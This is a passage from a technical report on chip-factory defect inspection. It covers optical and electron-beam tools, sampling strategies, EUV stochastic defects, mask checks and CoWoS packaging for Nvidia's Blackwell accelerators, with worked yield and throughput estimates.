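| KLA 2965 | Broadband plasma, deep ultraviolet to visible | Line monitoring, including gate-all-around transistors | None in KLA's product list |
| KLA Voyager 1035 | Laser scanning | Monitoring during a ramp, including photoresist layers | None in KLA's product list |
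| Hitachi DI4600 | Dark-field | Particles and defects on patterned wafers | About 20% above its predecessor |
| Hitachi LS9600 | Short-wavelength laser | Wafers without a pattern | About 2.6 times the previous generation |
| KLA macro tools | Fast, low-sensitivity optical scan | Large defects and wafer-wide patterns | Nearly 150 wafers an hour |

The only absolute figure is for macro tools, and it comes from KLA staff writing in Semiconductor Digest's *Process Watch* in the late 2010s. They add that macro tools aren't sensitive enough to replace broadband plasma or laser-scanning tools in advanced factories. A single figure for the more sensitive tools would mean little, because the same machine runs at very different speeds with different pixel sizes. An outsider therefore can't work out how many tools a 2-nanometre line needs by dividing its wafer volume by a rate from a brochure.

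### How much a factory inspects

Chipmakers don't usually publish how many inspection steps they use at 3 or 2 nanometres, and outsiders disagree about the trend. Castellano attributes KLA's recent results to customers adding inspection and measurement steps to each wafer. But Applied Materials says in *It's time for a new playbook for finding and correcting defects* that factories are limiting inspection steps because each scan has become more expensive. Applied Materials was arguing for a different approach to inspection, so it had a reason to stress the problem. The two accounts can also both be true. If process steps increase faster than inspections, a wafer can get more inspections but go through more process steps between them.

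Price and Sutherland point out that adding process steps raises the standard each step must meet, because losses compound. If each of 700 steps lost 0.05% of the dies, about 70% would survive. With 1,000 steps at the same loss rate, about 61% would survive. To get back to 70%, each step could lose only 0.036%, and the factory would need to detect correspondingly smaller problems.

The amount of inspection is partly a business decision. Factories that make both car chips and consumer chips with the same feature size use 1.5 to 2 times as many inspection steps for the car chips, according to benchmarking data in Semiconductor Digest. A typical factory for car chips needs 50% more process-control capacity than one for consumer products. Factories evidently could inspect consumer chips much more than they do.

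The same authors estimate that fewer than a quarter of lots usually go through any given inspection point. The sampling plan determines which lots are inspected. *A Literature Review on Sampling Techniques in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Nduhura-Munga, Rodriguez-Verjan and colleagues, 2013) sorts these plans into three types. A static plan fixes the rule in advance, such as inspecting one lot in five. An adaptive plan changes the rate when other measurements suggest trouble. A dynamic plan has no fixed rate and selects the most informative lots from those waiting, given the inspection capacity available at the time.

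Inspecting lots at fixed intervals can leave some tools unchecked. If a factory sends lots to five identical etching tools in strict rotation and inspects every tenth lot, every lot it inspects will have come from the same tool.

### One faulty tool

A line that starts 30,000 wafers a month processes about 41 an hour at each step. If five etching tools share a step, each handles about eight wafers an hour. If one of the five develops a fault and engineers notice after 24 hours, about 200 wafers will have gone through it. At Castellano's price for a 3-nanometre wafer, they would be worth $4.3 million when finished.

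If the factory had half the inspection capacity and took twice as long to notice the fault, the number of affected wafers would double to about 400, worth $8.6 million. Even if the fault ruined every die on them, the extra 200 wafers would be only 0.7% of the month's production. One such fault a month would hardly affect the supply of accelerators, but ten would lose the factory an extra 7% of its production. The loss from having too few inspection tools therefore depends heavily on how often such faults occur.

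Assuming that the delay doubles is somewhat pessimistic. Each etching tool finishes a 25-wafer lot about every three hours. If the factory inspects every tenth lot from each tool and a fault starts at a random time, the next inspected lot will come about 15 hours later on average. Transport, queueing, scanning, review and a decision take the other nine hours. Inspecting every twentieth lot doubles the 15 hours but need not lengthen those steps, so the delay rises to about 39 hours and the number of affected wafers to about 320. If the factory tried to keep inspecting every tenth lot with half the inspection tools, the queue could grow and the delay could more than double.

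In 2003 TSMC engineers described a system that avoids such queues by skipping inspections. According to Nduhura-Munga and colleagues, when use of the inspection tools rises above a set level, the software sends lots past inspection until the backlog clears, and when use drops too low, it sends extra lots in. TSMC got 10% more use out of its tools than it had with a static plan. The company was therefore willing to let some wafers through uninspected to keep them moving, but the system was built more than twenty years ago for temporary queues and doesn't show how TSMC would respond to a shortage lasting a year.

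A factory can also save time by scanning part of each wafer, but this makes small problems harder to notice. Sutherland and Price, in *Process Watch*, give the example of a step that normally leaves 40 to 60 defects of a certain type on a wafer, with an alarm set at 61. A tool that scans half the area might find 12 to 42 of them, because the number in the scanned half varies by chance. Doubling that count to estimate the whole wafer gives 24 to 84. The factory can leave the alarm at 61 and get many false alarms, or raise it to 85.

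Suppose a fab scans half of each wafer, doubles the count to estimate the total, and sets the alarm limit at 85 defects. A fault then raises the true count to 75. A full scan, with its lower limit, would catch the fault on the first wafer. The half scan frees half the tool's time, but it would trigger the alarm on only about one wafer in eight, because the scanned half would need to contain at least 43 defects.

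### Getting more from the same tools

Better sampling can replace some of the missing capacity. Intel gave each lot a risk score and inspected the riskiest first, which reduced excursions by 30% without more tools or a higher sampling rate. STMicroelectronics used a similar approach to reduce the number of lots processed between checks by more than 30%. Nduhura-Munga and colleagues, who collected both results, warn that a method that works in one factory can be useless in another and that companies rarely publish enough detail to compare methods.

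KLA staff give a larger figure in Semiconductor Digest's *Process Watch*. In their illustration, ten small faults occur at once. A factory with a poor monitoring strategy exposes about 40 lots before it finds them, while one with a good strategy exposes about 2.5. The good strategy catches more of the real defects and filters out more of the harmless ones. Few factories should expect a sixteenfold gain, because the example is KLA's own and shows how large the gap between a good and a poor strategy can be.

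An economic model by Nurani and colleagues, reviewed by Nduhura-Munga and colleagues, shows that beyond a certain level the cost of further inspection cancels the gain. This contradicts the rule in Cappel's presentation that over-inspecting is always cheaper than under-inspecting. A study by Intel and KLA lends the rule some support, since it found that the excursions missed under a reduced inspection plan could cancel all the plan's savings. The rule is probably sound for expensive wafers on a young process, where undetected faults are common and costly. It is less convincing for a mature process, and it comes from a company that sells inspection tools and would benefit if manufacturers followed it.

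### Random faults from EUV lithography

EUV lithography adds a kind of defect that appears even when every tool works correctly. An EUV photon has about 14 times the energy of a photon from the older 193-nanometre scanners, so the same dose contains one fourteenth as many photons. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 EUV photons fall on each square nanometre of the wafer, compared with about 290 at 193 nanometres.

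Photons arrive at random, and the fewer are expected, the more their number varies in proportion. About 4,600 photons fall on a contact hole 15 nanometres on a side, which carries a connection down to a transistor. If the photoresist absorbs a fifth of them, that is about 920, with a standard deviation of 30, or 3%. This variation is harmless for almost every hole, but an accelerator die might have ten billion holes in one layer, and a few would get at least 20% less light than intended. Random variation in the photoresist's chemistry adds to the effect. Some holes fail to open, some lines break and some neighbouring lines join, faults that engineers call stochastic defects.

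The failure rate has to be very low. If one hole in 100 billion fails, a die with ten billion holes has a 10% chance of containing a bad one, from this layer alone. Measuring such a low rate requires inspecting a large area. An electron microscope that examined a million holes would have one chance in 100,000 of finding a failure. A tool has to search 300 billion holes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is 30 dies, or almost half a wafer if the dies are the size of the GH100. Distinguishing a failure rate of one in 100 billion from twice that rate requires inspecting about a hundred dies. These figures are for a tool that catches every missing hole. A tool that catches one in five has to inspect five times the area.

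Engineers can reduce the area they inspect for stochastic defects by concentrating on the patterns most likely to fail, such as the narrowest gaps. They can't predict which copy of a pattern will fail, though, so they still have to spend time searching a very large number of copies. Optical tools can cover that area, but a missing hole 15 nanometres wide gives a weak signal, so the tools have to run in their slower, more sensitive modes, which lengthens inspection further.

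If inspection finds a fault after the pattern is developed but before etching, the factory can strip off the photoresist and print the layer again, because the pattern exists only in the photoresist at that stage. Etching makes the fault permanent. KLA lists after-develop inspection among the uses of its 3935.

Inspection measures stochastic defects but does not reduce them. The most direct way to reduce them is to expose the wafer to a higher dose of light, which makes the random variation smaller. A higher dose also takes the scanner longer, so the factory prints fewer wafers an hour. Better inspection data can show engineers how far they can safely lower the dose. Inspection would then help the factory get more wafers out of its scanners as well as more good dies from each wafer, though the gain would depend on how much extra dose the factory had been using as a safety margin.

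### A defect that repeats in every exposure

The scanner prints a mask's pattern some sixty or more times on every wafer, and a particle on the mask spoils the same spot each time. The particle spoils one die in six if the exposure field holds six dies, but if a single die fills the field, as the GH100 nearly does, it can spoil every die on the wafer unless the defect falls in a unit that Nvidia can switch off.

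A particle on a mask also puts more wafers at risk than a faulty etching tool does. Suppose the 30,000-wafer line makes only one product and uses one copy of the mask for a given layer. All 41 wafers an hour are exposed with that copy, so a 24-hour delay in finding the particle affects about 990 wafers, compared with 200 for the etching tool. If every affected wafer is a total loss, the factory loses 3.3% of the month's output. A factory with several copies of the mask would lose less, because only one copy would be dirty.

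Large dies also make mask defects harder to detect. Inspection tools usually compare a die with its neighbour. If a mask holds six dies and one has a defect, the tool can find it by comparing them. When the die is so large that the mask holds only one, the defect repeats in every die on the wafer and the comparison shows no difference. The tool then needs another reference, such as the chip's design or an image saved when the mask was clean. The same problem arises when a tool inspects the mask itself, because there is no second die to compare.

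### Inspecting EUV masks with EUV light

Masks for older scanners are glass plates that let light through. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so an EUV mask is a mirror made of dozens of thin alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, with the circuit pattern in an absorbing material on top. A bump only a nanometre or two high under the mirror can shift the reflected wave enough to spoil the printed pattern. Inspection with 193-nanometre light may barely detect the bump, because most of that light reflects from the top of the stack. Actinic inspection uses 13.5-nanometre EUV light, which penetrates the layers and reflects from the mask as it does in the scanner.

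The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor Equipment* puts Lasertec's share of the market for actinic mask inspection tools at about 90%. Lasertec sold the first commercial actinic tool in 2017, for mask blanks, which have no pattern yet, and added a tool for patterned masks in 2019. Its revenue grew 18% to 251.5 billion yen in the year to June 2025, with an operating margin of about 49%. A margin that high suggests customers have had few alternatives.

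Scorpion Capital, a short seller that profits if Lasertec's shares fall, disputed this account in June 2024. It alleged that Lasertec's tools had trouble inspecting masks through a pellicle, the thin membrane that keeps particles off the pattern, and that customers went back to older KLA tools. Many EUV pellicles block the longer wavelengths that older tools use, so inspecting through them is one of the main reasons to pay for an EUV source. *Semiconductor Equipment* cites Lasertec's later results in response. Rising sales are evidence that chipmakers still want the tools, but they don't show how well the tools work through a pellicle or how often factories use them for that.

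A near-monopoly in actinic inspection would limit chip output only if factories had no other way to clear a mask for use. Factories can inspect masks already in production without EUV light, but the alternatives for new masks are weaker.

### Checking masks in use

A clean mask can pick up particles in the scanner, so factories have to requalify it at intervals. They can inspect it in a mask-inspection tool, or they can leave the pellicle on, print a wafer and look for defects that repeat in every field, a method called print check. Anantha uses the 190 to 260 nanometre band of KLA's broadband plasma inspectors for print check and presents the method as a complement to KLA's mask-inspection tools.

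The search is far more sensitive to defects that repeat in every field. At a threshold of five standard deviations, noise alone would flag about 16 million pixels on the wafer in the earlier example. If the tool keeps only those that appear at the same position in at least three of 60 fields, and the noise differs from field to field, the expected number of false alarms falls to about 0.002. A defect on the mask appears in all 60 fields, so it can pass this test even when its signal is too weak to stand out in any one of them. Averaging the 60 images similarly improves sensitivity by reducing the noise by a factor of almost eight.

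Print check is useful because it shows only what the scanner prints, not harmless marks on the mask. But it takes up time on the wafer inspectors, running in their most sensitive modes. A factory short of broadband plasma tools has to divide them among checking masks, measuring stochastic defects and watching for faulty process tools. It would be sensible to cut the mask checks last.

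## Electron-beam inspection of gate-all-around transistors

Some defects that ruin a 2-nanometre chip form underneath parts of the transistor, where optical inspection tools can hardly detect them. Silicon absorbs most 250-nanometre ultraviolet light within about 10 nanometres of the surface. Longer wavelengths go deeper, but small defects scatter them much more weakly. An electron beam can resolve far smaller features than light can, and can reveal some buried faults by their electrical effects. But one beam would need almost three months to scan a whole wafer in fine detail.

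### Defects under and behind the transistor

In a gate-all-around transistor, current flows through a stack of thin silicon sheets, and the gate that turns it on and off wraps around each sheet. To build the stack, the factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium (SiGe). It etches back the edges of the SiGe layers and fills the recesses with an insulator, which separates the gate from the source and drain, the two ends of the transistor. Later it etches away the rest of the SiGe, leaving the silicon sheets suspended, and fills the gaps around them with a thin insulator and the gate metal.

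Much of this work is done sideways, under material that stays in place. If the recess is too shallow, the insulator will be too thin and the gate may short to the drain. If some SiGe remains between two sheets, the gate can't wrap around them. Applied Materials notes in slides on these structures that there is no direct line of sight to the recesses.

Some advanced processes, including Intel's 18A but not TSMC's N2, also move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. According to Electronics360, the factory has to thin the wafer to less than 100 nanometres, which may require bonding it to a carrier wafer for support. It then connects the backside metal to the transistors through vertical connections called vias, leaving the transistors with wiring above and below them. Bonding also distorts the wafer slightly, so a via can miss the metal it should land on. In *Backside Power Demands Innovation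 in eBeam Metrology*, Applied Materials also treats alignment as one of the main new problems.

### Imaging with electrons

A scanning electron microscope moves a focused beam across the wafer and counts the electrons that come back from each point. A 1,000-electronvolt (1 keV) electron has a wavelength of about 0.04 nanometres, roughly 5,000 times shorter than that of the light in an optical inspector. The microscope can focus the beam to a spot a few nanometres wide.

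The beam knocks slow electrons, called secondary electrons, out of the top few nanometres of the wafer. Edges release more of them than flat areas do, so the counts form a picture of the surface. Some of the beam's electrons also bounce back out after striking atoms deeper down. Heavy atoms such as germanium produce more of these backscattered electrons than silicon does, so they can reveal SiGe under the surface.

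An electron beam needs more energy to reach deeper into a transistor. Kazmiruk and Savitskaja estimate that a 1 keV beam scatters through a zone of silicon 32 nanometres across, and that the zone's width grows with the beam energy to the power 5/3. At 10 keV it would be about 1.5 micrometres, more than enough to reach the bottom of a nanosheet stack. But the electrons spread out on the way, which blurs the image, and the signal from the surface can hide the signal from buried material. In *Solution of SEM signal enhancement of buried patterns and buried defects*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues at ASML reduced the surface signal by filtering out the slowest and fastest returning electrons, which come mainly from the surface. They tried the filter on nanosheet wafers with different amounts of leftover SiGe and got a clearer image of the buried material.

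Imec has tested a high-energy beam on similar structures. *In-line metrology and inspection for hidden structure of lateral gate-all-around devices* (2026) reports that the microscope detected voids in insulating walls and SiGe residues at different depths. It also measured the SiGe recess at 163 places on a wafer, with a few cross-sections as a reference. The test structures lacked the hard mask and dummy gate, temporary layers that would cover these features during manufacturing, so the result doesn't yet show that the method works on production wafers. The 163 measurements are enough for metrology, in this case mapping how the recess varies across a wafer, but far too few to find a rare defect among billions of transistors.

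*3D Atomic-Scale Metrology of Strain Relaxation and Roughness in Gate-All-Around (GAA) Transistors* (2025) used electron ptychography, a laboratory method that reconstructs a structure in three dimensions from the way it scatters electrons, to image buried defects and rough interfaces. In simulations of a silicon, silicon dioxide and hafnium oxide interface, ptychography put the layers at the right depth, while one of the two other methods stretched them and the other barely showed the silicon. Because ptychography needs a thin slice cut from the wafer, engineers can use it to help explain a defect but not to search production wafers for one.

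### Voltage contrast

The beam can also test a connection without touching it. Suppose 1.5 secondary electrons leave a metal contact for every electron that arrives. If the contact connects to the silicon below, electrons flow up to replace those lost, and the contact stays neutral and looks bright. If the connection is broken, the contact becomes positively charged. Secondary electrons have only a few electronvolts of energy, so a volt or two pulls many of them back, and the contact looks dark. This difference in brightness is called voltage contrast.

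A gate contact normally looks dark because the gate's insulator isolates it from the silicon. If the gate has shorted to the drain, charge can flow and the contact looks bright. Operators can also choose beam conditions that give isolated parts a negative charge instead of a positive one. Those parts then repel secondary electrons towards the detector and look brighter than their neighbours.

An isolated contact with a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads must lose a net 1,000 electrons for its voltage to rise by 1.6 volts. A beam of 1 nanoampere delivers about 6 billion electrons a second, so if 1.5 electrons leave the contact for every one that arrives, this takes about a third of a microsecond. But a fast tool spends only about 10 nanoseconds on each pixel. Tools can charge the whole area first with a broad "flood" beam.

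Chipmakers have confirmed that voltage contrast finds faults that optical inspection misses. In *e-Beam Detection of Buried Open Defects in Semiconductor Device*, Owusu-Boahen, Kuo and other engineers at Samsung's factory in Austin say volume production increasingly uses electron beams because optical inspection fails to detect new defects that reduce yield. In *Electron beam inspection of in-process semiconductor wafers*, McCord dates KLA's first electron-beam inspection tool to the mid-1990s and gives contact holes that were not etched deeply enough as a typical defect it finds.

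*Contact holes in vertical electrode structures analyzed by voltage contrast-SEM* (Gu, Hyun and colleagues, 2023) compared voltage contrast with a microscope that touches each contact with a conducting tip and measures the current. A contact's brightness indicated its state only at a suitable beam voltage.

Voltage contrast also shows that a path is faulty but not where the fault lies, so finding the exact place may take a second technique. In *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA*, engineers combined voltage contrast with fine probes that touch individual points in 2-nanometre test circuits, because optical methods alone could no longer distinguish neighbouring parts.

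Backside wiring makes voltage contrast harder to use. The layer that bonds the two wafers is an insulator, so charge can't drain away through the wafer. It builds up and deflects the beam, according to PDF Solutions' *DirectScan redefining e-beam inspection for next generation semiconductors*. Imec is exploring whether voltage contrast can still show how well backside vias land on their metal. *In-device overlay study using high landing-energy SEM and VC during backside patterning*, by Sarkar, Saroj and colleagues, describes shifting the pattern by known amounts and comparing the shift with the brightness of the vias. It reports a correlation between the two, but parts of the study were still under way.

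### Eighty-two days per wafer

A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 7 × 10^16 square nanometres, or 7 × 10^14 pixels measuring 10 nanometres on each side. At 100 million pixels a second, one beam would take about 7 million seconds, or 82 days, to scan the whole wafer. Twenty-five beams working perfectly in parallel would take 3.3 days.

Factories allow much less time for inspection. In Semiconductor Engineering's *E-beam inspection proves essential for advanced nodes*, Michael Yu of PDF Solutions puts the limit at a little under two hours, because a wafer can't wait longer than that between process steps. In two hours, one beam covers 72 square millimetres, less than a tenth of a GH100 die. Twenty-five ideal beams would cover a little more than two dies, and scanning the whole wafer would take almost 1,000 beams.

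The time falls with the square of the pixel width and in proportion to the area scanned:

| Approach, at 100 million pixels a second per beam | Time for one wafer |
|---|---|
| One beam, 10-nanometre pixels | 82 days |
| Ten times the throughput of one beam | 8.2 days |
| 25 ideal beams | 3.3 days |
| One beam, 50-nanometre pixels | 3.3 days |
| One beam, 100-nanometre pixels | 20 hours |
| One beam, 1% of the area | 20 hours |
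| Ten times the throughput, 1% of the area | 2 hours |

These times don't include moving the wafer, focusing, or processing the images. No single change is enough to meet the two-hour limit, so a factory has to combine changes or inspect only a small sample.

### Why the beam can't simply move faster

Electrons arrive at random, as EUV photons do, so a pixel that averages N detected electrons varies by about √N. Kazmiruk and Savitskaja assume that the detector collects one electron for every ten in the beam. For a 20% difference in brightness to be three times the noise, the detector must collect 225 electrons per pixel, which requires 2,250 in the beam. Delivering those in 10 nanoseconds requires a beam current of 36 nanoamperes. A low-energy beam releases more secondary electrons, so the detector might collect 75 for every 100 that arrive, and about 5 nanoamperes would be enough.

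Raising the current reduces resolution, because electrons in a beam repel each other and spread into a larger spot. Better electron sources help somewhat. Applied Materials uses cold field emission, which produces a brighter beam from a source at room temperature, and claims up to 50% better resolution and up to ten times the imaging speed.

In the first example, each square nanometre receives about 22 electrons, and in the second about 3. Kazmiruk and Savitskaja give about 6 electrons per square nanometre as the dose that exposes PMMA, a photoresist for electron beams, so inspecting a photoresist layer can alter the pattern. Adding beams saves time but doesn't reduce the dose, because each pixel still needs the same number of electrons.

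Insulating surfaces collect charge during the scan, which distorts the image and pushes the beam off target. Lower beam energies reduce charging and damage but weaken the signal. Warping also moves parts of the wafer surface out of focus, and thinned, bonded wafers are more likely to warp.

### Scanning only selected places

The largest claimed time savings come from skipping most of the wafer. A conventional tool scans an area line by line, including insulator that gives no useful voltage contrast. PDF Solutions' eProbe uses the chip's design to jump from one contact to the next. In one of the company's examples, only 3 of the 120 metres of metal lines in a wiring layer needed inspection. In another, looking for shorts between gate and drain required checking only 1% of the contacts. A different kind of short required checking 30% of the contacts, but the tool still scanned less than 10%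 of the area. The company claims the method is 20 to 100 times faster than a conventional single-beam tool and can check billions of contacts an hour.

Suppose the tool checks 3 billion contacts an hour. If each of 63 large dies has ten billion contacts in a layer and 1% of them are relevant, inspecting a full wafer would take about two hours. In one hour, the tool would have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that affects one contact in a billion. For the stochastic defects in the earlier example, which affect one hole in 100 billion, it would need 100 hours to have the same chance.

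The eProbe also leaves less charge on the wafer because it skips so much of the area. PDF Solutions reports that it has inspected wafers with backside wiring this way, and that two of its tools are in high-volume manufacturing at leading logic factories, with a third on the way. However, engineers must know which contacts to check, and the tool will miss a stray particle in any area it skips.

Factories can also add test structures to the wafer to make faults easier to detect. In *Novel E-beam Techniques for Inspection and Monitoring* (2022), Strojwas, Brozek and colleagues at PDF Solutions place these structures in filler cells, the gaps that designers leave between working circuits. Each structure has exposed pads that change brightness if a specific connection fails. The team used this system on processes down to 4 nanometres to find buried systematic defects and measure how much variation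 the process could tolerate. The structures take up little useful area, but they only represent the layouts that engineers thought to copy, so an accelerator with an unusual layout can still fail somewhere else.

### Using light to direct the beam

Another way to choose where to inspect with the electron beam is to scan the wafer with light first. Song, Gao and colleagues (2016) inspected a wafer's copper wiring with a bright-field optical tool and gave the coordinates of suspected defects to an electron-beam tool. Some of the suspected defects appeared as dark contacts in the electron-beam images, and cross-sections confirmed that these contacts had buried voids. This approach can cover the whole wafer, but it misses faults that produce no optical signal, including many inside a nanosheet stack.

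Inspection also depends on having enough electron microscopes to examine suspected defects. Applied Materials says the number of candidates sent for electron-beam review has risen ten- to a hundredfold. The company claims that its SEMVision H20 review system, launched in February 2025, delivers results up to three times as fast as earlier techniques. Even at that speed, reviewing ten times as many candidates would take more than three times as long. A factory would have to review a smaller share of them or buy more tools.

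### Adding beams

ASML has gone furthest with multiple beams. Its *HMI eScan 1000* had nine beams, and ASML claimed it was up to 600% faster than earlier tools. Its successor, the eScan 1100, has 25 beams in a five-by-five grid. When the first customer installed one in April 2022, ASML (2022) said its throughput was up to 15 times that of a single-beam tool. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives a figure of 10 times for advanced logic and DRAM, which is 40% of what 25 ideal beams would deliver. Part of the shortfall is probably because each beam carries a lower current to limit repulsion between electrons, and so must spend longer on each pixel.

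Even at ten times the speed, a complete scan with 10-nanometre pixels would take more than eight days. ASML's "full wafer fingerprint", which it describes capturing within an acceptable time, is a map of where defects occur, made by scanning a number of chips across the wafer. Such a map can show, for instance, that faults are concentrated at the wafer's edge, without covering every transistor.

### Larger pixels and machine learning

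An electron-beam tool can inspect a whole wafer by using larger pixels if the features are large enough. *Full-Wafer Voltage Contrast Inspection for Detection of BEOL Defects* (Hafer, Patterson and colleagues, 2015) describes doing this for metal wiring layers at GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker. Voltage contrast suits this well because a break a few nanometres wide can darken a wire several micrometres long, so the tool has to resolve the wire but not the break. On the tightest layers of a 2-nanometre chip, where the wires are about 15 nanometres wide, very large pixels would blur several wires together.

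Machine learning might recover some of the detail. In *Towards Improved Semiconductor Defect Inspection for high-NA EUVL based on SEMI-SuperYOLO-NAS*, Chen, Deforce and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network at imec to find and classify defects in coarse images. They took an existing detector, YOLO-NAS, and added a branch that learns to reconstruct the sharp image from the coarse one, which trains the network to pick up finer detail. They used YOLO-NAS without that branch as the baseline.

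The researchers used two sets of images of parallel lines. The first had 1,324 images, each 1,024 pixels wide, taken after the photoresist was developed, with five types of defect. The second had 527 images, each 480 pixels wide, taken after etching, with four types. They conclude that the method can raise an imaging tool's throughput about eightfold. In their measurements, halving an image's width roughly halved the time needed to take it, so reducing the width from 1,024 pixels to 128 would account for that gain.

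That figure is probably optimistic for a production line. The coarse images came from shrinking sharp ones in software, and a real fast scan could be noisier. Every original image also contained at least one defect, whereas an inspection tool scans mostly clean patterns and needs a very low rate of false alarms. The images also showed simple lines rather than the buried parts of a nanosheet transistor. An eightfold gain would reduce the 82 days to about ten.

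Machine learning is already used for a more modest task, sorting the images that review tools take. Applied Materials' Ran Alkoken told Semiconductor Engineering that this had cut manual review work by as much as 50% in production factories. He gave no dataset or baseline, so the figure is hard to compare with imec's. Automated sorting would save engineers' time more than beam time.

### Tools on sale

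The other suppliers publish fewer figures. KLA launched its eSL10 in 2020 and sells it as a companion to its broadband plasma tools. Hitachi High-Tech (2021) introduced the GS1000 to inspect wide areas at high speed. Its *GT2000 High-Precision Electron Beam Metrology System* (2023) describes a later tool that measures three-dimensional devices and has a mode that limits damage to photoresist. In *HMI eScan 1100*, ASML also makes a claim about the smallest defects its tool can detect.

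| Tool | Main use | Maker's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials SEMVision H20 | Reviewing suspected defects | Up to 3 times faster than earlier techniques |
| Applied Materials PrimeVision 10 | Inspection | Cold field emission gives up to 10 times the imaging speed |
| ASML eScan 1100 | Inspection with 25 beams | 10 to 15 times single-beam throughput; pattern defects down to 7 nm |
| KLA eSL10 | Inspection alongside optical tools | Captures critical defects that optical tools miss |
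| Hitachi High-Tech GS1000 | Wide-area inspection | High speed, no multiple given |
| Hitachi High-Tech GT2000 | Metrology | High-speed measurement at many points |
| PDF Solutions eProbe | Voltage contrast at selected contacts | 20 to 100 times faster than single-beam tools |

All the speeds in the table come from the makers, and each maker compares its tool with a different baseline, so the figures can't be used to rank the tools. The eProbe's claimed 100-fold speedup is for checking selected contacts, while the eScan 1100 images whole areas. The studies from Samsung, GlobalFoundries and imec are better evidence that the methods work, but they don't measure the throughput of these products.

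### An addition to optical inspection

Electron beams are supplementing optical inspection, and the arithmetic gives little reason to expect them to replace it soon. A factory still needs light to search whole wafers for particles and scratches, and electron beams to find buried electrical faults and the smallest pattern defects. LEDinside's *KLA-Tencor Announces New eS805(TM) Electron-Beam Inspection System* reported that when KLA launched that earlier electron-beam tool in 2013, its head of wafer inspection, Bobby Bell, expected optical inspection to remain dominant because of its speed. KLA had a large optical business to protect, but Applied Materials, whose strength is in electron beams, is also investing in both. In its *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Applied Materials said that the most advanced logic and DRAM chips need more electron-beam steps, and that it was also introducing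 new optical inspection products. It expected its process-control business to grow by more than 50% in 2026.

A factory that is short of electron-beam tools may not discover a buried fault until the electrical test at the end of the line. ASML claims that its multi-beam tool gives engineers results up to one and a half months before that test. In the earlier example of a production ramp, finding the fault one and a half months later would reduce the first year's output of good dies by roughly 2% to 7%, about half the loss from a three-month delay. This estimate assumes that the main yield problem is a buried fault that no other check could find sooner. Electrical measurements partway through production would catch some such faults earlier, which would reduce the loss.

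## Packaging Nvidia's Blackwell on CoWoS

Nvidia's B200 accelerator, from its Blackwell generation, has two compute dies, each nearly as large as the exposure field, and eight HBM stacks. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes one from a Supermicro server, with HBM3E memory from SK Hynix. The B200 was Nvidia's first design to use CoWoS-L, a newer version of TSMC's "chip on wafer on substrate" packaging method.

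The package can fail even if all ten parts pass their own tests. A package of this type depends on close to a million solder or copper joints, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Progress In Wafer And Package Level Defect Inspection*, and most of them are hidden once the parts are in place.

### An interposer built from small pieces

The original version of the method, CoWoS-S, uses a single slab of silicon as the interposer. A slab larger than the exposure field needs field stitching, as Cerebras's chip does. Hu, Liang and colleagues report in *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* that TSMC joined four patterns to make an interposer of about 2,500 square millimetres. They write that making a much larger one would slow the scanner, make errors at the joins harder to control and leave room for few interposers on each wafer. Larger slabs are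 also harder to handle because thin silicon is brittle, as Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) of the research firm SemiAnalysis point out in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*.

A large slab is also more likely to contain a defect. Suppose the interposer has a defect density of 0.01 per square centimetre, a tenth of the value used earlier for compute dies, because its wiring is much coarser. The Poisson model then gives a yield of 78% for a slab of 2,500 square millimetres, compared with 99.5% for a piece of 50 square millimetres.

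CoWoS-L connects neighbouring dies with small silicon bridges, which carry dense wiring in copper lines as narrow as 0.8 micrometres. A moulded resin fills the space around the bridges. TSMC can test the bridges before assembly and use only the good ones, but it has many more pieces to place, and the finished interposer combines materials that expand at different rates when heated.

### Assembly, step by step

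TSMC has not published its inspection plan for Blackwell, so this section describes the checks that toolmakers and packaging engineers recommend for packages of this type. The order of assembly comes from Hu and colleagues' account of CoWoS-L.

TSMC first builds the interposer. It forms copper posts on a temporary carrier wafer, places the tested bridges among them, fills the gaps with moulding compound, polishes the surface flat and adds a layer of wiring on top. The main risk is that a bridge ends up in the wrong place. Bhoumik, Bailey and Chakrabarty (2025) list the typical faults of moulded wafers: dies shift, the wafer warps, and some parts stick out after moulding, so the next layer of wiring doesn't line up. Optical tools can measure the positions and find broken or shorted lines. Leftover photoresist and other organic residues are harder for these tools to detect because they are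 transparent, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Catching Critical Defects In TSVs And Stacked Chips*.

The compute dies need microbumps, solder-tipped connections that join them to the interposer at intervals of 30 to 60 micrometres. A microbump that is too short may not touch its pad, and one with too much solder may bridge to its neighbour, so height matters more than appearance. John Hoffman of Nordson, which makes inspection tools, told Semiconductor Engineering that customers want to measure the bumps' copper pillars halfway through the process, before stripping the photoresist that shaped them. The photoresist's thickness determines how tall the pillars grow, so measuring at this stage lets engineers check both the pillars' height and its cause.

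Sawing the wafer into dies can start cracks that later spread. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so infrared inspection can find cracks inside a die as well as at its surface.

TSMC then places the compute dies and HBM stacks on the interposer and melts the solder. Some bumps may miss their pads or not join at all. In a "head-in-pillow" defect, two solder surfaces press together without merging, and the weak connection can pass an electrical test but fail later. Cameras can check only the joints at the edge of a die. X-rays pass through the silicon and show all the bumps, because solder absorbs more X-rays than silicon does.

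After bonding, a liquid resin called underfill flows into the gap beneath the dies and hardens around the bumps to support them. Trapped air forms voids that leave the surrounding bumps unsupported. Moulding compound then covers the sides of the dies. Acoustic microscopy is good at detecting thin layers of air between solids, which X-rays show poorly. The tool sends pulses of ultrasound through water into the part, and any boundary with air reflects almost all of the sound, so voids, cracks and separated layers (delamination) show up strongly.

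TSMC next adds wiring and larger solder bumps, called C4 bumps, to the underside of the interposer before sawing the wafer into separate modules. TSMC's *CoWoS* page lists its first CoWoS-L interposer in volume production at 3.5 exposure fields, or about 2,900 square millimetres. A wafer has room for about 16 of them. By this stage one wafer of B200 packages would carry about 32 compute dies and 128 memory stacks, all of which are lost if a saw or polishing tool damages the whole wafer.

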